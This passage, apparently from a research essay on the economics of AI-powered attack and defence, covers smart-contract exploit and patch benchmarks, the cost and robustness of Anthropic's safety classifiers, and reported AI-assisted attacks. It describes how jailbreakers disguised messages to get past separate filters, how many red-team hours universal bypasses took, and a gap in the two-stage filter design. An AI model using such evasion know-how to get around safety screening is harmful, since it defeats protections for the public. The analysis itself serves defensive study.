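| GPT-5.5 | $1.30 (37.5%) | $2.39 (43.7%) | $2.31 (23.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.97 (32.5%) | $3.27 (43.3%) | $5.13 (19.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.59 (33.8%) | $4.45 (42.3%) | $4.92 (21.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.05 (22.6%) | $0.37 (36.6%) | $0.59 (7.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.77 (37.2%) | $14.92 (20.2%) | $21.86 (1.1%) |

Costs in this table range from 5 cents for detection with DeepSeek to $21.86 for patching with Gemini, a more than 400-fold difference that comes mostly from the choice of model. Within a single model, an attempt at patching cost between 0.97 and 1.6 times as much as an attempt at exploitation, so attack and repair were about equally expensive per attempt.

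Repairs failed more often, though. Dividing GPT-5.5's fees by its scores gives $9.87 per working patch and $5.47 per exploit that takes as much as the original thief did. The figures are about $23 and $10.50 for Opus 4.7, and about $8 and $1 for DeepSeek. The exploitation score is the average share of the original profit that the agent recovered, not a success rate, so the repair and attack figures are only roughly comparable. A successful repair seems to cost about two to eight times as much as a successful attack with the same model, excluding Gemini, which produced almost no usable patches.

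Unlike an attacker, a defender has to keep the system working for legitimate users. Gemini's patches stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but nearly all of them also blocked those users. GPT-5.5's patches stopped it in 47.9%, and about half of those preserved normal use. The defending agents in Balassone and colleagues' matches also often disrupted the services they were supposed to protect.

The agents also received different amounts of help on each task. For detection, they got only the contract's location and the date. For exploitation, they also learned the type and position of the flaw, and for patching they received records of the actual attack as well. A real attacker would have to find the flaw before exploiting it, and a defender would usually have to repair it without having seen the attack. The researchers used 200 cases for exploitation and 94 for patching. Most of the contracts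 left out of the patching set could not be altered once their owners had put them on the blockchain.

Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that somebody had already exploited. In practice, an attacker would also pay to examine contracts without one, and a defender would have to deal with false alarms. GPT-5.5's attacks took a nominal $57.4 million across 200 cases for about $480 in fees, but this doesn't show that an attacker could earn a similar return. Some models' training data may also have included accounts of the older thefts. Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% at detecting flaws from before its training cutoff and 20.9% at detecting later ones.

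These results concern ordinary programming errors, so they apply to AI-powered defences only by analogy. A repair to a trained model is probably harder to confirm, because replaying one attack can't show that retraining has removed the whole blind spot.

### AI safety filters have become cheaper to run

The cost of screening can also fall quickly. The best-documented example is Anthropic's classifiers, which block attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19.

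A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described how the company had cut that cost. The original system checked the user's message and the chatbot's answer separately, so attackers could disguise each one well enough to get it past its filter. The researchers replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run.

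The researchers then put a smaller model in front of the larger one. The small model reads everything and passes on only the most suspicious material, about 10% of the total. It doesn't refuse anything itself, so a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a lost customer. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally, the researchers replaced the small model with a probe, which adds very little cost because it is a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot has already produced while writing its answer.

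| System | Running cost, with the original design at 100 | High-risk weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer filters | 100 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 |
| Small model, then large model | 28 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | under 4 | fewest of the four |

If the original design still added 23.7% to the chatbot's cost, the newest version would add about 0.9%. This estimate is rough because the underlying models have changed. The newest version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would be about 5,000 exchanges a day for a service that handles ten million.

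The filter also became harder to beat as it became cheaper to run. Testers found four methods that got the original design to answer all eight forbidden questions in detail, and reported an average of 27 hours' work per method. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. At $15,000 for a month of 160 hours, the labour cost rises from about $2,500 to about $9,400, though a single method is a weak basis for the second figure. More than 1,700 hours of testing produced no such method against the newest version.

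Anthropic designed the filters and ran the tests, and the results apply to a narrow group of subjects. Experts working outside the company's reward scheme also bypassed the two-model version with universal methods, using automated tools and considerable effort. Even so, the published figures are good evidence that a defender can reduce running costs while raising the attacker's labour costs.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the most capable AI systems are becoming so expensive to run that defenders may be unable to use them everywhere, while attackers can use them on a few chosen targets. If an AI examination cost $500 per system, a company with 2,000 systems would pay $1 million to examine them all once, while an attacker who picked 20 of them would pay $10,000.

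CNAS is forecasting costs rather than measuring them, and its forecast assumes that defenders need the best model for everything. The two-stage filter avoids that expense by sending only a tenth of the traffic to the larger model. This creates a weakness, because the second stage never checks what the first stage passes. The method also needs an inexpensive way to spot what looks suspicious, and there may not be one for a flaw buried in old software.

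### Large organisations and small ones

A large defender can spread its fixed costs over more devices. The hypothetical malware detector took $274,000 of compute to train, which is $2.74 per device if it protects 100,000 devices and $2,740 per device if it protects 100. Small organisations get most of this benefit by buying a product instead of training one, but they still have to install it, read its alarms and repair their own systems.

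Many businesses lack basic defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2025 UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The share that actually installs updates within two weeks may be lower, because staff don't always follow policy.

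The paper calls such firms "trailing-edge organisations" and argues that many have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce. Irregular makes the same argument about a software company with 50 employees, which faces few expert attacks because experts have more valuable targets. If AI makes each attack cheaper, smaller targets become worth attacking. For example, an attack that costs $5,000 and succeeds one time in ten pays only if the victim is worth more than $50,000 to the attacker. At $100 per attack and the same success rate, the threshold falls to $1,000. Neither source includes counts of attacks on small firms to show that this shift has happened.

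The case for defenders rests largely on advantages that big organisations have already begun to use. They can search their own source code for flaws before release, whereas attackers often have to work from the finished program. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and fixed it before release. At a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seven teams' AI systems together found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*.

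That essay, by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, offers what they call speculation about how such tools might spread. Software companies could search for flaws and repair them automatically before each release. Later, customers might repair other companies' products themselves instead of waiting for an update, though this would raise questions about whether the repair is correct and who is liable if it isn't.

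One repair or one shared detection can also protect many organisations, which is why Bono favours large platforms that pool signals from their customers. But a repair to ordinary software protects only those who install the update, and Verizon's repair figures suggest that many take weeks to do so.

Finding more flaws also adds work before it improves security. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, points out that people still have to sort through the growing number of bug reports. It blames the resulting backlog for the closure of programmes that reward people for reporting bugs, including the one run by cURL, a widely used data-transfer program. A company with a large security team can absorb some of this work, but a volunteer project may have to stop accepting reports.

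### What incident reports leave out

The available accounts of real attacks mostly describe what attackers did rather than what they spent. The Schneier essay lists several cases from 2025. Russian malware used a language model to write commands for exploring a victim's computer and stealing data. One criminal had Claude break into networks, choose what to steal and decide how much money to demand. Another used Claude to create and sell ransomware that he advertised as able to evade detection.

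*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites two attacks from 2026. One is JadePuffer, which it describes as the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. The other targeted Thailand's finance ministry and used openly available agent software. The paper also reviews reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on misuse of their models. In those reports, attackers mostly used the models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing malicious software and composing phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack.

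Neither account reports what any attacker spent or describes anyone searching a particular AI-powered defence for inputs it mishandles. Happe and colleagues write that some state-backed groups used language models to analyse defences, but that could mean anything from reading product manuals to testing a detector. Both accounts are brief summaries, so the original investigations may contain more detail.

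The group that Sophos found testing its tools against commercial endpoint products is a closer match, but the group's tests don't separate the products' trained models from their other checks.

Incident reports are also a poor way to estimate how common such searches are. An AI company can report only the misuse it notices on its own service, and it can't see an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware. A defender that finds an intrusion months later may know which file got through but not how many others the attacker tried first.
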